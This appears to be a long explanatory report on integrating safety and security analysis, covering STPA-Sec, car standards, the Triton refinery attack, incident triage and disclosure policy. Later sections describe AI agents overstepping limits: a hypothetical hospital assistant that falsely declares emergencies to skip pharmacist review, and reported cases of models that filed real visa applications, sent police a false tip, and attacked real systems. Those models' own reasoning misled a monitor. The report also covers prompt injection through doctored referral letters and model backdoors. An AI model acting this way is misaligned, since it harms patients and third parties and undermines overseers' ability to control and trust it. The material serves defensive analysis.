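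The hospital can put rough numbers on the choice. In two weeks the assistant makes 5,600 suggestions, and at the accidental rate of 1 overdose in 100,000 the hospital expects 0.056 overdoses. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the untested update contains a fault that makes overdoses ten times as common. Installing it at once then adds

1/10 × 9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.05

expected overdoses. Each malicious letter that arrives while the hospital waits also adds 0.05, because 1 in 20 succeeds. If the fix works, the hospital should install it immediately when it expects more than one such letter in the fortnight, and otherwise wait. That expectation can change quickly. Menon and Vidalis list public knowledge of a vulnerability among the things that alter the likelihood of an attack, so B's announcement of the fix could itself tip the balance. The hospital could also stop the assistant from reading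 letters until the tests finish, provided that somebody else reads them for allergies.

The third conflict is over how much the log should keep. After a wrong dose, an investigator wants the exact text the assistant read, the weight it used and the dose it displayed. A log with that much detail is also a second copy of the patients' records that a thief could steal. Hospital C could delete the full text after a month and keep only weights, units and doses, but if the overdose is discovered later than that, the log will no longer contain the doctored letter.

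Menon and Vidalis collect about twenty conflicts of this sort, including these:

| Issue | Safety engineers tend to | Security engineers tend to |
|---|---|---|
| Backup components | Use different designs, so that one fault cannot stop them all | Worry that each extra supplier offers another way in |
| Encryption | Add it only where the benefit justifies the complexity | Encourage it for all sensitive data |
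| Timing | Want a known limit on how long each operation takes | Sometimes add random delays, so that timings do not give away secret keys |
| A part behaving strangely | Bring the whole installation to a safe state first | Isolate the part or switch it off |
| An incident in progress | Stop it at once | Sometimes let it run, to gather evidence or protect something more valuable |

Menon and Vidalis propose defence in depth, which means overlapping protections, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. Developers settle a conflict in favour of either safety or security, then add a layer to cover what the other lost. The badge on the override is one such layer. The idea is sensible, but Menon and Vidalis leave testing it on a real case to future work, and every layer adds complexity, which safety engineers try to avoid.

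### Adding an attacker to a safety analysis

Many pairs of safety and security measures don't conflict, so engineers first have to find the ones that do. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists four possible relationships between measures. One measure may depend on another, as the pharmacist's check depends on nobody tampering with the screen. Two measures may also conflict, be unrelated, or reinforce each other. Requiring a unit on every weight helps against both the forgetful nurse and the intruder.

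STPA-Sec, the security extension of STPA, adds questions about an adversary to the last step. In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, Leveson applies it to an aircraft whose automatic brakes fail to engage after landing. An accidental cause might be a wet runway, where the wheels slide instead of turning, so the brake computer gets no sign that the aircraft has landed. She then adds deliberate causes, such as someone faking the wheel-speed signal. The security analyst can thus get from the safety analysis a list of false readings that an attacker might want to produce.

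A thief who copies patient records causes no false reading or unsafe dose, so a list of such failures will not lead an analyst to the theft. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) warns that the method can overlook confidentiality for this reason. Torkildson and colleagues tried to address this by including loss of information among the accidents to prevent. They found some threats this way, but concluded that the method could still miss a weakness such as badly encrypted stored data, because no control command depends on it.

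Finding conflicts also requires comparing the resulting constraints in pairs. "The ward must be able to give an emergency drug within two minutes" and "nobody may release a drug without the pharmacist's approval" each look reasonable alone but can conflict. Forty constraints make 780 pairs, so software would help. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method by Pereira and colleagues that combines STPA with a NIST risk framework and detects such conflicts automatically.

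### Two standards for one car

Car engineers analyze safety and security separately and connect the two analyses. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring the networks inside vehicles, describes the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262, which can draw on older methods such as FMEA. Engineers rate each dangerous malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control.

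*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) sets out the second standard's threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers describe the damage an attack could do to road users and rate its safety, financial, operational and privacy impacts from negligible to severe. They then trace the paths an attacker could take and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. In one suggested method, they add up scores for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the most feasible one, as the hospital's attack tree did.

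Security teams mainly reuse the hazard analysis in their impact rating, whose criteria come from ISO 26262, according to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026). If the hazard analysts find that sudden full braking on a motorway could kill, the security team can adopt that severity rating and look for ways an attacker could send a false brake command. The other two hazard ratings, exposure and controllability, do not transfer. A car may spend only 5 per cent of its time in fast, dense traffic, but an attacker can wait for that traffic and choose a bend where the driver is least able to recover.

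The security team must also report its findings to the safety team. Suppose the security team adds a digital signature to every brake command, and checking it takes a tenth of a second. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car travels 3 metres in that time, and the safety team must decide whether it can still stop soon enough. The two teams must also agree on what the brakes should do when a signature fails the check. Ignoring the command stops a forger, but it also discards a genuine command garbled by electrical noise, so the teams face the same choice as with the two electric locks.

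When engineers accept a risk because of an assumption, they record the reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which they can monitor later. For instance, the assumption that attackers must be inside the car is no longer true once the owner plugs in a wireless device. In practice, safety and security teams often communicate poorly. Fockel, Schubert and colleagues, from the research institute Fraunhofer IEM and the car maker BMW, write that the industry runs safety and security analyses separately, which hinders communication and increases development effort.

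### The attack on a refinery's safety system

Many hazardous plants have a separate safety system that automatically shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. Suppose a process exceeds its safe limits once in 10 years and its safety system fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who disables the safety system raises the expected accident rate to once in 10 years without touching the process itself.

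In 2017 hackers broke into a safety system at a Saudi refinery and installed malware that researchers call Triton. E&E News, an energy news outlet, identified the plant as Petro Rabigh in *The Inside Story of the World's Most Dangerous Malware* (2019). That June, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no obvious reason. Specialists from its manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. On 4 August the safety system acted again while the control-room screens looked normal, and this time investigators found the malware. The plant was down for more than a week.

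*Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022) alleges that the conspirators designed the Triton malware to stop a refinery's safety system from working while everything appeared normal. They failed because the malware caused a fault. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022), written for the research organisation MITRE, explains that the safety system shut the process down when a check of its own code failed. The rule of stopping when in doubt was meant for accidents, but here it exposed an attack. The refinery lost production but suffered no physical damage.

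Safety knowledge was less useful for the diagnosis. Jeffries and colleagues report that the people supporting the safety system did not at first recognise a cybersecurity problem, and that the company consulted security specialists only after repeated failures. E&E News reports that analysts consider the June examination a missed opportunity. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian research institute in 2020. In 2022 prosecutors unsealed charges, which no court has tested, against one of its employees. They say the conspirators also tried and failed to hack a US company with similar refineries in 2018.

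### One control problem or two crafts

Leveson calls safety and security "two sides of the same coin". She defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause, so security is part of safety. On her account, accidents and attacks are both failures to keep a system within its limits. She thinks security engineers focus too much on protecting information and keeping intruders out, which has proved nearly impossible, and too little on keeping the system under control once someone is inside.

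The Triton attack supports Leveson on several points. Jeffries and colleagues cite a finding that the attackers were in the refinery's corporate network for at least a year before they reached the safety system. They also recommend physical protections, much like Leveson's speed limiter for centrifuges. Pressure relief valves, for example, work whether a hacker or a broken sensor caused the pressure. An analyst using STPA-Sec could have included the safety controller in the control diagram and asked who could alter it.

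It is less clear that the analyst would have found how the attackers got in. According to E&E News, they entered through a badly configured firewall and could overwrite only those controllers that someone had left in "program" mode. A diagram of the plant in normal operation would show neither weakness. Leveson could fairly reply that a complete diagram includes maintenance and the office network, but security specialists routinely look for both kinds of weakness.

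In *The Integration of Safety and Security Requirements* (1999), Eames and Moffett raise the older objection to merging. In a passage that Torkildson and colleagues quote, they warn that a unified approach could prevent a thorough analysis of either safety or security, and might "actually hide the requirements conflicts that it aims to resolve". One can imagine a single team writing "the door must allow safe and authorised passage" and moving on, whereas two teams would have written incompatible requirements and someone would have had to choose between them. Eames and Moffett also saw problems with keeping the work separate. They used an air traffic control system to show how separate teams end up with different models of the same system and documents that are hard to compare.

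### What the comparisons measured

Leveson says that about a hundred comparisons, including some by companies on their own systems, have all favoured her approach over traditional ones, but she gives no figures. Even if every result holds, the advantage could come from STPA itself rather than from combining safety with security.

Direct comparisons of joint and separate analysis are hard to find. In a 2018 study, Torkildson and colleagues applied three joint methods to Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. The methods were STPA with STPA-Sec; FMVEA, which adds attacks to an FMEA table; and CHASSIS, which starts from diagrams of how people might use or misuse the system.

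| Method | Hours | Problems it was best at finding |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55 | Failures of, or attacks on, a single component |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | 105 | Interactions between components or people |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | Steps done in the wrong order |

The hours are only a rough guide, because the FMVEA covered just the onboard computer and the same team used the methods one after another. All three methods analyze safety and security together, so the study cannot show whether this works better than analyzing them separately.

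*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019), a follow-up study of the same boat, added ordinary security techniques to STPA-Sec. A data-flow diagram, which maps where information travels, revealed five new threats, misuse cases revealed two, and an attack tree revealed one. The team then did the security analysis before the safety analysis and found further communications whose compromise could make the boat act unsafely. This is some evidence against Leveson's claim that security adds only a few scenarios at the end. But the team was analysing the boat for the second time, with a fuller diagram, so practice may explain part of the gain.

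*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) had a stronger design but looked only at safety. In it, 21 students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA covered more of the software safety requirements but took these beginners longer, which supports Leveson on coverage and counts against her claim of lower cost. In another controlled experiment, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that bow-tie safety diagrams can also express security threats. This makes a shared notation practical, but using one doesn't require people to merge their analyses.

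A better experiment would give perhaps forty teams the same system, in which the organisers had planted hazards, vulnerabilities and conflicts. Half the teams would analyse safety and security together. The other half, with the same total hours and mix of skills, would split into safety and security groups and compare results at the end. If the joint teams found as many data leaks and recorded as many conflicts as the others, the critics' main points would no longer hold. If they recorded fewer conflicts, Eames and Moffett would look right. Planted problems cover only what the organisers thought of, so incident reports would be a useful second source if they recorded which analysis had covered the failed part and what it had missed. For now, the evidence slightly favours using one shared diagram of the system, searching it separately for safety and security problems, and then meeting to compare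 the constraints.

### When an AI agent finds the way round

These methods mostly identify parts that fail and people who attack. The Anthropic model that filed real visa applications to finish its task was not a failed part or a human attacker.

Something similar could happen at hospital C. Suppose B's next version lets the assistant place orders, and B trains it to get drugs to patients quickly. A quarter of orders wait a long time for the pharmacist. Orders marked as emergencies skip the queue, so the assistant starts marking the slow ones as emergencies. Of 400 orders a day, 100 now bypass the pharmacist, and 1 in 2,000 of those is wrong. The expected number of overdoses in a year is

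36,500/2,000 + 109,500/100,000 ≈ 19,

compared with 1.5 before.

An attacker using the override would cause both the bypass and the wrong dose, which makes an attempt 50,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary order. The agent causes only the bypass, and any wrong dose occurs by chance. Each of its false emergencies is therefore 50 times as dangerous as an ordinary order, but it produces 100 of them every day.

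A hazard analyst and a threat modeller could both miss an agent that uses the emergency override whenever it speeds up an order. The hazard analyst might estimate how often tired staff press the override by mistake, but that rate would not apply to the agent. The threat modeller would look for someone who wants to harm a patient. The hospital therefore needs a threat model of the agent itself, covering what its training rewards, what information it has and which commands its account permits. The analyst should assume that the agent will find the easiest way round a check, as an attacker would, but should still use the accident figures to estimate what happens afterwards. STPA can include the result, because "the assistant declares an emergency when there is none" is a harmful command like any other.

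The choice of safeguard also depends on whether it must stop a person or an AI agent. Requiring a staff badge at the drug cabinet stops the agent, which has no badge. Requiring a written reason for the emergency might deter a hurried nurse, but a language model can write a convincing one.

Torkildson and colleagues concluded in 2018 that none of their three methods would be enough for highly intelligent systems that learn, and called for continuous verification as such systems learn. That still seems right for agents built on language models. A new version from developer A might find a route that the old one didn't, so the two weeks of testing before an update would have to include a search for new routes.

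Hospital C might want a second AI system to monitor the first. Menon and Vidalis note that advanced security monitoring relies on AI, but existing safety standards do not recommend AI for the most critical systems. If the monitor delays orders, an agent trained for speed also has a reason to bypass it, so the agent's account must not have permission to change the monitor's settings.

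## Sorting an incident: accident, attack or an agent acting uninstructed

The pharmacist at hospital C who sees 660 milligrams on the screen should reject the dose whatever caused it, but the hospital's next steps depend on the cause. A nurse may have left out a unit, an outsider may have hidden an instruction in a referral letter, or the assistant, if it can place orders itself, may have found a shortcut that nobody intended. Somebody has to do a rough first sorting, or triage, before all the facts are in, and four questions are enough to do it. That person should copy the log first, since the hospital may delete the full text after a month.

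### Four questions and the evidence for each

The first step in triage is to establish who or what started the event. The investigator works backwards from the wrong dose to the earliest abnormal step, using records such as the edit history of the child's weight, the text the assistant read and any connections to outside systems. If a nurse typed 44 without a unit at nine and nobody has changed the entry since, the event started with the nurse. If the entry had a unit at nine but not at noon, the investigator needs to know whose account removed it.

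Sorting an incident requires someone to keep the logs and read them. After Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and whose job it was to review them.

The investigator determines separately whether anyone directed the event, because the person who started it may not have asked for the result. The nurse, for example, did not direct the event. The investigator reads all the text the assistant could have taken instructions from, including integrator B's standing instructions, the requests staff typed and every document the assistant opened. The investigator needs the text as the assistant received it, because an attacker can hide instructions from clinicians by writing them in white on a white page.

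The investigator also needs to know what the event harmed, and often needs outside help to find out. The hospital can examine the child and check whether the drug left the pharmacy. But if an agent sends something to another organisation's computers, the sender's logs show only what was sent, and the recipient has to check what it did there.

The last question is whether someone could now repeat the event on purpose. The best way to find out is to have a tester try to reproduce it on a copy of the system, with only the access an outsider would have. Even a pure accident can be repeatable. The OECD post arguing that safety and security are not the same describes an accident in which a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person was fined. Anyone who has heard of this could print a neighbour's number on a shirt. According to the post, security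 staff need to know how easily people could exploit such a fault, how many already know about it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its parts. The OECD's reporting framework does not cover these points.

### Acting on partial evidence

The answers rarely arrive together. Hospital C expects 73 accidental wrong doses a year. Suppose outsiders also send five doctored letters a year and half of them work. Before anyone looks at the details, the chance that a given wrong dose came from an attack is

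2.5/(73 + 2.5) ≈ 3%.

Now suppose the wrong dose appeared on an understaffed night shift. Half of the accidental ones do, and all of the attacker's do, so the chance rises to 2.5/(36.5 + 2.5), or about 6 per cent. Suppose the child's record also contains a referral letter that arrived that day, which would be true of only 1 in 20 accidental cases. The chance is then

2.5/(1.8 + 2.5) ≈ 58%.

Neither fact is strong evidence alone, and an attacker who learns that the hospital reasons this way can send the letter a week early. The decisive evidence is the assistant's input. If reading it takes ten minutes, doing so for every wrong dose takes less than 13 hours a year. The hospital can reserve the arithmetic for decisions with greater consequences, such as whether to switch the assistant off during an investigation.

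### What the federal definitions cover

Under the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, a control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions", meaning actions that neither the agent's operator nor an adversary directed. The limits the agent breaches can be implicit. The incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

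An agent that obeys a planted prompt is therefore following instructions from someone other than its operator. The agencies treat an intentionally backdoored model the same way. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that a chosen trigger sets off. The agencies do not regard the resulting actions in either case as the primary cause of a control incident.

This rule is harder to apply to backdoors than to prompts. A planted prompt leaves its text in the log, but someone may have installed a backdoor months earlier, during training, so the session log might show only an ordinary request followed by a strange act. In practice, when investigators call an action uninstructed, they usually mean that nobody has found an instruction.

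A control incident is defined by its source and a cybersecurity incident by its target, so one event can be both. Fortune (2026) reported such a case, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause only a control incident. The doctored letter at hospital C was a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the assistant did what an attacker told it to do.

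The missing unit is probably neither a cybersecurity incident nor a control incident. The assistant stayed within its task and the pharmacist had a chance to object, so the error did not compromise the kind of limit the guidance describes. NIST's wider work on incident management does include malfunctions, and NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents. For now, anyone doing triage needs a third label, ordinary accident, and a way to refer cases to the people who handle patient safety.

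A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The classification depends on how close the agent came to breaching its limits, whether or not anybody was in danger. Suppose the assistant marks a slow order as an emergency. If a filter rejects the false emergency and returns the order to the pharmacist's queue, that is a control near miss. If the order skips the pharmacist, it is a control incident even when the dose is correct. A safety engineer would call it a near miss when the pharmacist catches the 660 milligrams, but it isn't a control near miss.

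### Twenty visa applications

The questions can be applied to Anthropic's visa case. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays a State Department official's account that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August through a public form, and that it compromised none of the department's systems. Anthropic notified the department on 8 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) the next day, without naming the agency.

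The event started when the practice form failed to load. As far as the published accounts show, nobody told the model to use the live site instead. The harm was small, at most some unwanted records and the time it took to deal with them. An attacker wouldn't need the model to repeat this harm, since anybody with a browser could already send the department an unfinished application. The new risk is that an attacker could exploit how the model reacts to a broken page.

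Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right. It is less clear whether the episode was "significant". The agencies leave a scoring system for severity to future work, and Anthropic considers the episode much less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. But the model left its practice environment repeatedly, and 19 of the 20 applications came months after the first. If someone had noticed and classified the single application in May, restricting the model's web access then could have prevented the rest.

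Whether the State Department had a cybersecurity incident is less clear. Its systems were intact, but the legal definition also covers violations of acceptable-use policies, so the answer may depend on the website's terms.

Small changes to the facts would change the label:

| Changed fact | Who directed the filing | Label | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page contains a planted instruction to use the live form | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident | Stop the model obeying text it finds on web pages |
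| Someone backdoored the model to file applications | An attacker | Cybersecurity incident | Replace the model and find out who had access to it |
| A tester enters the live address by mistake | The operator, unintentionally | Accident | Separate live addresses from practice ones |
| An attacker takes the practice form offline, and the model finds the live one itself | Nobody | Control incident, plus a cybersecurity incident at the practice site | Restrict where the model can go |

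The last row is hard to sort by intent. A malicious person is involved, but that person never asked for the visa applications and may not have expected them.

The definition is also hard to apply to a user's request. If an Anthropic employee running the test had asked for 20 live filings, the operator would have directed them, and there would be no control incident. But suppose a customer of a public product asks an agent to submit an application today, and the agent breaks its operator's rules to do it. If "operator" means the company running the agent, the customer is neither the operator nor an adversary, so the definition, read literally, makes the action uninstructed even though the customer asked for it. If the customer uses a jailbreak to get the same result, the customer counts as an adversary and the action is instructed. The log entries for the two cases could look similar, and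 the investigator would have to guess at the customer's motives. The guidance would be easier to apply if it mentioned users.

Vague instructions cause similar trouble. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told a model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model used its tip form to tell police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

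The false murder tip is better read as a breach of an implicit limit, since no sensible tester would want one, although one could argue that the model did what Anthropic asked. However, the more limits an investigator treats as implicit, the easier it is to classify any embarrassing result as a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to state the scope and restrictions of each task clearly to prevent incidents, and doing so also makes incidents much easier to sort afterwards.

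### When the test is at fault

Anthropic has already had to reclassify a set of incidents. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three cases in which its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Each model's task was to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe the real targets were part of the exercise.

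In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and attributed the incidents to misalignment as well. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. The July account had relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models from partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they were shown.

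One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems had installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

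Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The same label can cover different faults, so a reminder about authorisation might help with one model but do little for the other.

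The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* classifies the incidents differently, as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. This view has some merit, because the same firm built all the tests, including one behind a fourth incident that Anthropic found in August. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four.

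But the misconfiguration cannot fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. The incidents belong under both headings. The federal guidance allows for this, since its examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error.

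An investigator should therefore give little weight to a model's own explanation when deciding whether an action was an honest mistake. Such explanations can also mislead automated investigators. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to also classify the environment as simulated.

### What a wrong label costs

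If hospital C records a doctored letter as a nurse's mistake, it will remind the nurses about units, but the next doctored letter will still have a 1 in 20 chance of causing an overdose. A similar error happened at the Saudi refinery in June 2017. Specialists who examined a safety controller treated it as faulty equipment, and the attackers kept their access until August.

If the hospital instead files a missing unit as tampering, it may change passwords and block referral letters while the form still accepts a number without a unit. The hospital can then expect about as many accidental overdoses as before. This mistake is also more comfortable for whoever designed the form. Security staff who think there is an attacker may also keep the report to themselves, so other hospitals with the same form won't hear about the problem.

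The OECD post calls for clear escalation paths from safety incidents to security incidents, because people often cannot tell at first whether an incident is evidence of a vulnerability. Hospital C's safety staff could refer any case to security staff if the assistant's input contains something that reads like a command, the record has an unexplained edit, or a tester reproduces the error from outside.

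Security staff who find no attacker should return the case to safety staff with a note of what they searched, since searching a week of logs cannot rule out an intruder who arrived a month ago. Without that note, safety staff may assume there was no intruder. Both groups can start repairs in the meantime, and the case can stay marked as unresolved. Anthropic's change of mind is a good reason to let people reopen the case later.

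### Whether intent should decide what gets reported

Sorting incidents by intent helps people inside an organisation choose a repair, but it is a poor test of whether to report. Anthropic had its own models, their written reasoning and the means to rerun them, and it still took about six weeks to revise its account. Some of its evidence about what happened inside the models remains weak. If the law required reports only of attacks, a company with an unresolved case would have a good reason to leave it unresolved.

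The US definition of a cybersecurity incident mostly avoids this difficulty, because it depends on what happened to the information and whether anyone had authority to do it. Under a proposal called SAFE, intent likewise does not decide whether an event is reportable. The control-incident definition avoids only part of the difficulty. It requires no judgement about the AI system's intent, but someone still has to establish that nobody directed the action. Hoefer notes that the White House's AI task force, which has told developers to disclose incidents, is looking at a broader range of events, including hacks and jailbreaks.

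If reporting rules ignored intent, Hospital C would have to report 73 accidental wrong doses a year, nearly all of them harmless because the pharmacist caught them, and a few attacks could get lost among these reports. Requiring reports only for actual harm would reduce the number but also leave out most attacks, since the pharmacist usually catches those too. It would be better to report any event that did serious harm, breached a limit on an agent or could be repeated by an outsider. The hospital can usually establish these things before it knows anyone's motives.

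## Deciding who may know, and when

If hospital C reports the missing unit, the report will help other hospitals, but it will also help anyone who might delete a unit on purpose. Soldiers, spies and software engineers have had to choose between warning people and keeping quiet, and they have changed their minds more than once about which to do.

### Need-to-know and the revolt against it

Need-to-know took much of its modern form during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the US atomic bomb project, divided the work so that most people knew their own task and little about anyone else's. After the war, US agencies applied the same rule to classified information in general. A security clearance made someone eligible to see secrets, but they still needed a reason to see any particular one. The rule limits how much a spy or a careless talker can give away.

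Hiding a defence works better against first-time attackers than against those who already know about it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. A trespasser may well fall in on the first visit, but one who survives will step around the pit next time and can tell friends where it is. The owner can respond by digging more pits or moving them, so that every visit is like a first visit.

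Computer security engineers had their own reasons to keep secrets. Passwords and encryption keys are useless once outsiders have them. Secrecy about an unrepaired flaw seems justified too, because often only the vendor's programmers can repair it, so telling anyone else adds risk without helping to fix it.

That argument assumes the programmers will fix flaws promptly. By the 1990s, researchers who thought vendors were ignoring them had begun to publish flaws on open mailing lists, sometimes with working attack code. They called this full disclosure. Nizovtsev and Thursby summarise the dispute in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*. Opponents thought the practice was irresponsible because it made attacks easier. Supporters replied that every user's system is different, so users need more than a bare warning to protect themselves. They also thought vendors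 rushed products to market and would test more carefully if flaws embarrassed them publicly.

Both sides were partly right. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that researchers' full disclosure of flaws led to earlier and more widespread attacks than limited disclosure did. But Arora and colleagues, whose work Nizovtsev and Thursby review, found that instant disclosure made vendors release patches faster.

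Nizovtsev and Thursby ask why a user who only wants to avoid attacks would publish a flaw. In their model, a user who keeps quiet leaves the flaw for someone else to find. If 10 of every 100 potential finders are attackers, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the next finder will exploit it, and each later discovery carries the same risk. Publishing the flaw sets off a wave of attacks that forces the vendor to release a patch, which ends the danger. Publishing can therefore be the safer choice, sometimes for everybody. Attackers in the model never publish, because a patch would stop them from exploiting the flaw. The result depends on the vendor producing a patch at once, which is a large assumption when vendors have many flaws to fix.

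Most of the industry settled on a compromise. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the responsible developers first and the public after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic describes the convention as 90 days from discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days from the patch, so that users have time to install it. The developer gets some privacy but cannot sit on the problem indefinitely. (Legal deadlines for telling governments are a separate matter.)

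### Need-to-share and the leaks that followed

Companies can also warn one another without warning the public. Under a 1998 presidential directive, US industries began to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where banks, for example, tell other banks about attacks. Economists had some doubts about these centres, because members can benefit from others' reports without contributing their own. In a preliminary analysis, Nizovtsev and Thursby found that such coalitions help only under fairly restrictive conditions.

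The largest challenge to need-to-know came from intelligence work itself. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission criticised US agencies for withholding information from one another. Officials faced no punishment for failing to share and bore none of the consequences of classifying too much. The Commission wanted a culture of "need-to-share" instead. As the Center for American Progress points out, need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need the information. At hospital C, the person who could explain a strange dose might be a nurse in another city who saw the same thing in March, but nobody at C knows that nurse exists.

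Agencies reasonably objected to sharing reports, since a report can reveal how they obtained its information. The Commission proposed that they separate the information from its sources and methods when they first write a report, so that they could share the information more widely. Congress then passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, required action to make the sharing of terrorism information effective.

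Rules were probably only part of the problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a study by the 9/11 Commission's staff rejected the popular view that Justice Department memos from 1995 were to blame for the failure to share, calling it an oversimplification. Sharing also had drawbacks. The Commission observed that by 2004 officials were circulating practically every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president.

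Wide access also made large leaks possible. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables, along with many military reports. She could read the cables because the department had made them available on a military network. The department then cut that network off from its cable database, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats. After the contractor Edward Snowden took a large number of documents from the NSA in 2013, the agency began requiring two people for some system administration work.

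The agencies kept sharing but monitored readers more closely, which seems sensible. Manning's job might have required some of those cables, but it cannot have required all of them, and an agency that records who reads what can detect such excessive access. Hospital C could likewise let safety staff at any hospital search its incident reports while checking for any account that downloads all of them.

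### Swire's four cases

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, begins with two slogans that cannot both be right. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, whereas wartime posters said that loose lips sink ships. His model has two variables, how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Together they give four cases, to which the table adds examples from the hospital:

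| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | *Open source*: a flaw in common software that attackers can easily find for themselves | *Information sharing*: signs of a current attack, which other hospitals could watch for and the attacker could change |
| **Helps defenders little** | *Public domain*: the hospital's address | *Military*: which ward the extra pharmacist is guarding tonight |

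Secrecy is clearly best in the military case and disclosure in the open-source case. The choice hardly matters in the public-domain case. The information-sharing case is the difficult one, and the usual answer is to choose the audience carefully.

Swire judges how much disclosure would help attackers by how closely each attack resembles a first attempt. This depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn each time, and whether they share what they learn. An army that storms a walled city risks many lives on each attempt, while a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from a bedroom. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. The traps would deter an attacker with only one copy, but an attacker with many could try each way in turn and then post the one that works online.

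Hidden surveillance is an exception. A hidden camera can stay useful after many burglaries because a burglar who walks past it learns nothing, whereas one who falls into a pit learns where it is. By the same reasoning, B could disclose that it screens referral letters for instructions but keep secret exactly which phrases raise an alarm.

The value of disclosure to defenders depends largely on who has to act. A general can order a unit to change its defences without telling anyone else, but a software company cannot do this with millions of customers. Swire considers what would happen if Microsoft told only authorised representatives how to repair a flaw in its email program. Thousands of people would need to know, and the secret would probably leak. Disclosure helps defenders most when there are many users, no private way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with authority to make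 them install the repair.

### What Swire's critics said

Swire posted his paper to the Full Disclosure mailing list for comments, and some were blunt. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, thought comparisons with the physical world were useless. Aitel (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, asked Swire whether he would know if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. This is a good objection to the pit analogy, because the pit's owner can see that someone has fallen in, but a software company may not know that attackers have already found a flaw.

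Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, also complained that Swire used "attack" both for studying a program to find its weaknesses and for breaking into somebody's computer. Researchers who have the program on their own machine can rerun it as often as they like, so a trap that freezes it does not hinder them. Swire answered that some programs run only on other people's computers, so researchers cannot always do this.

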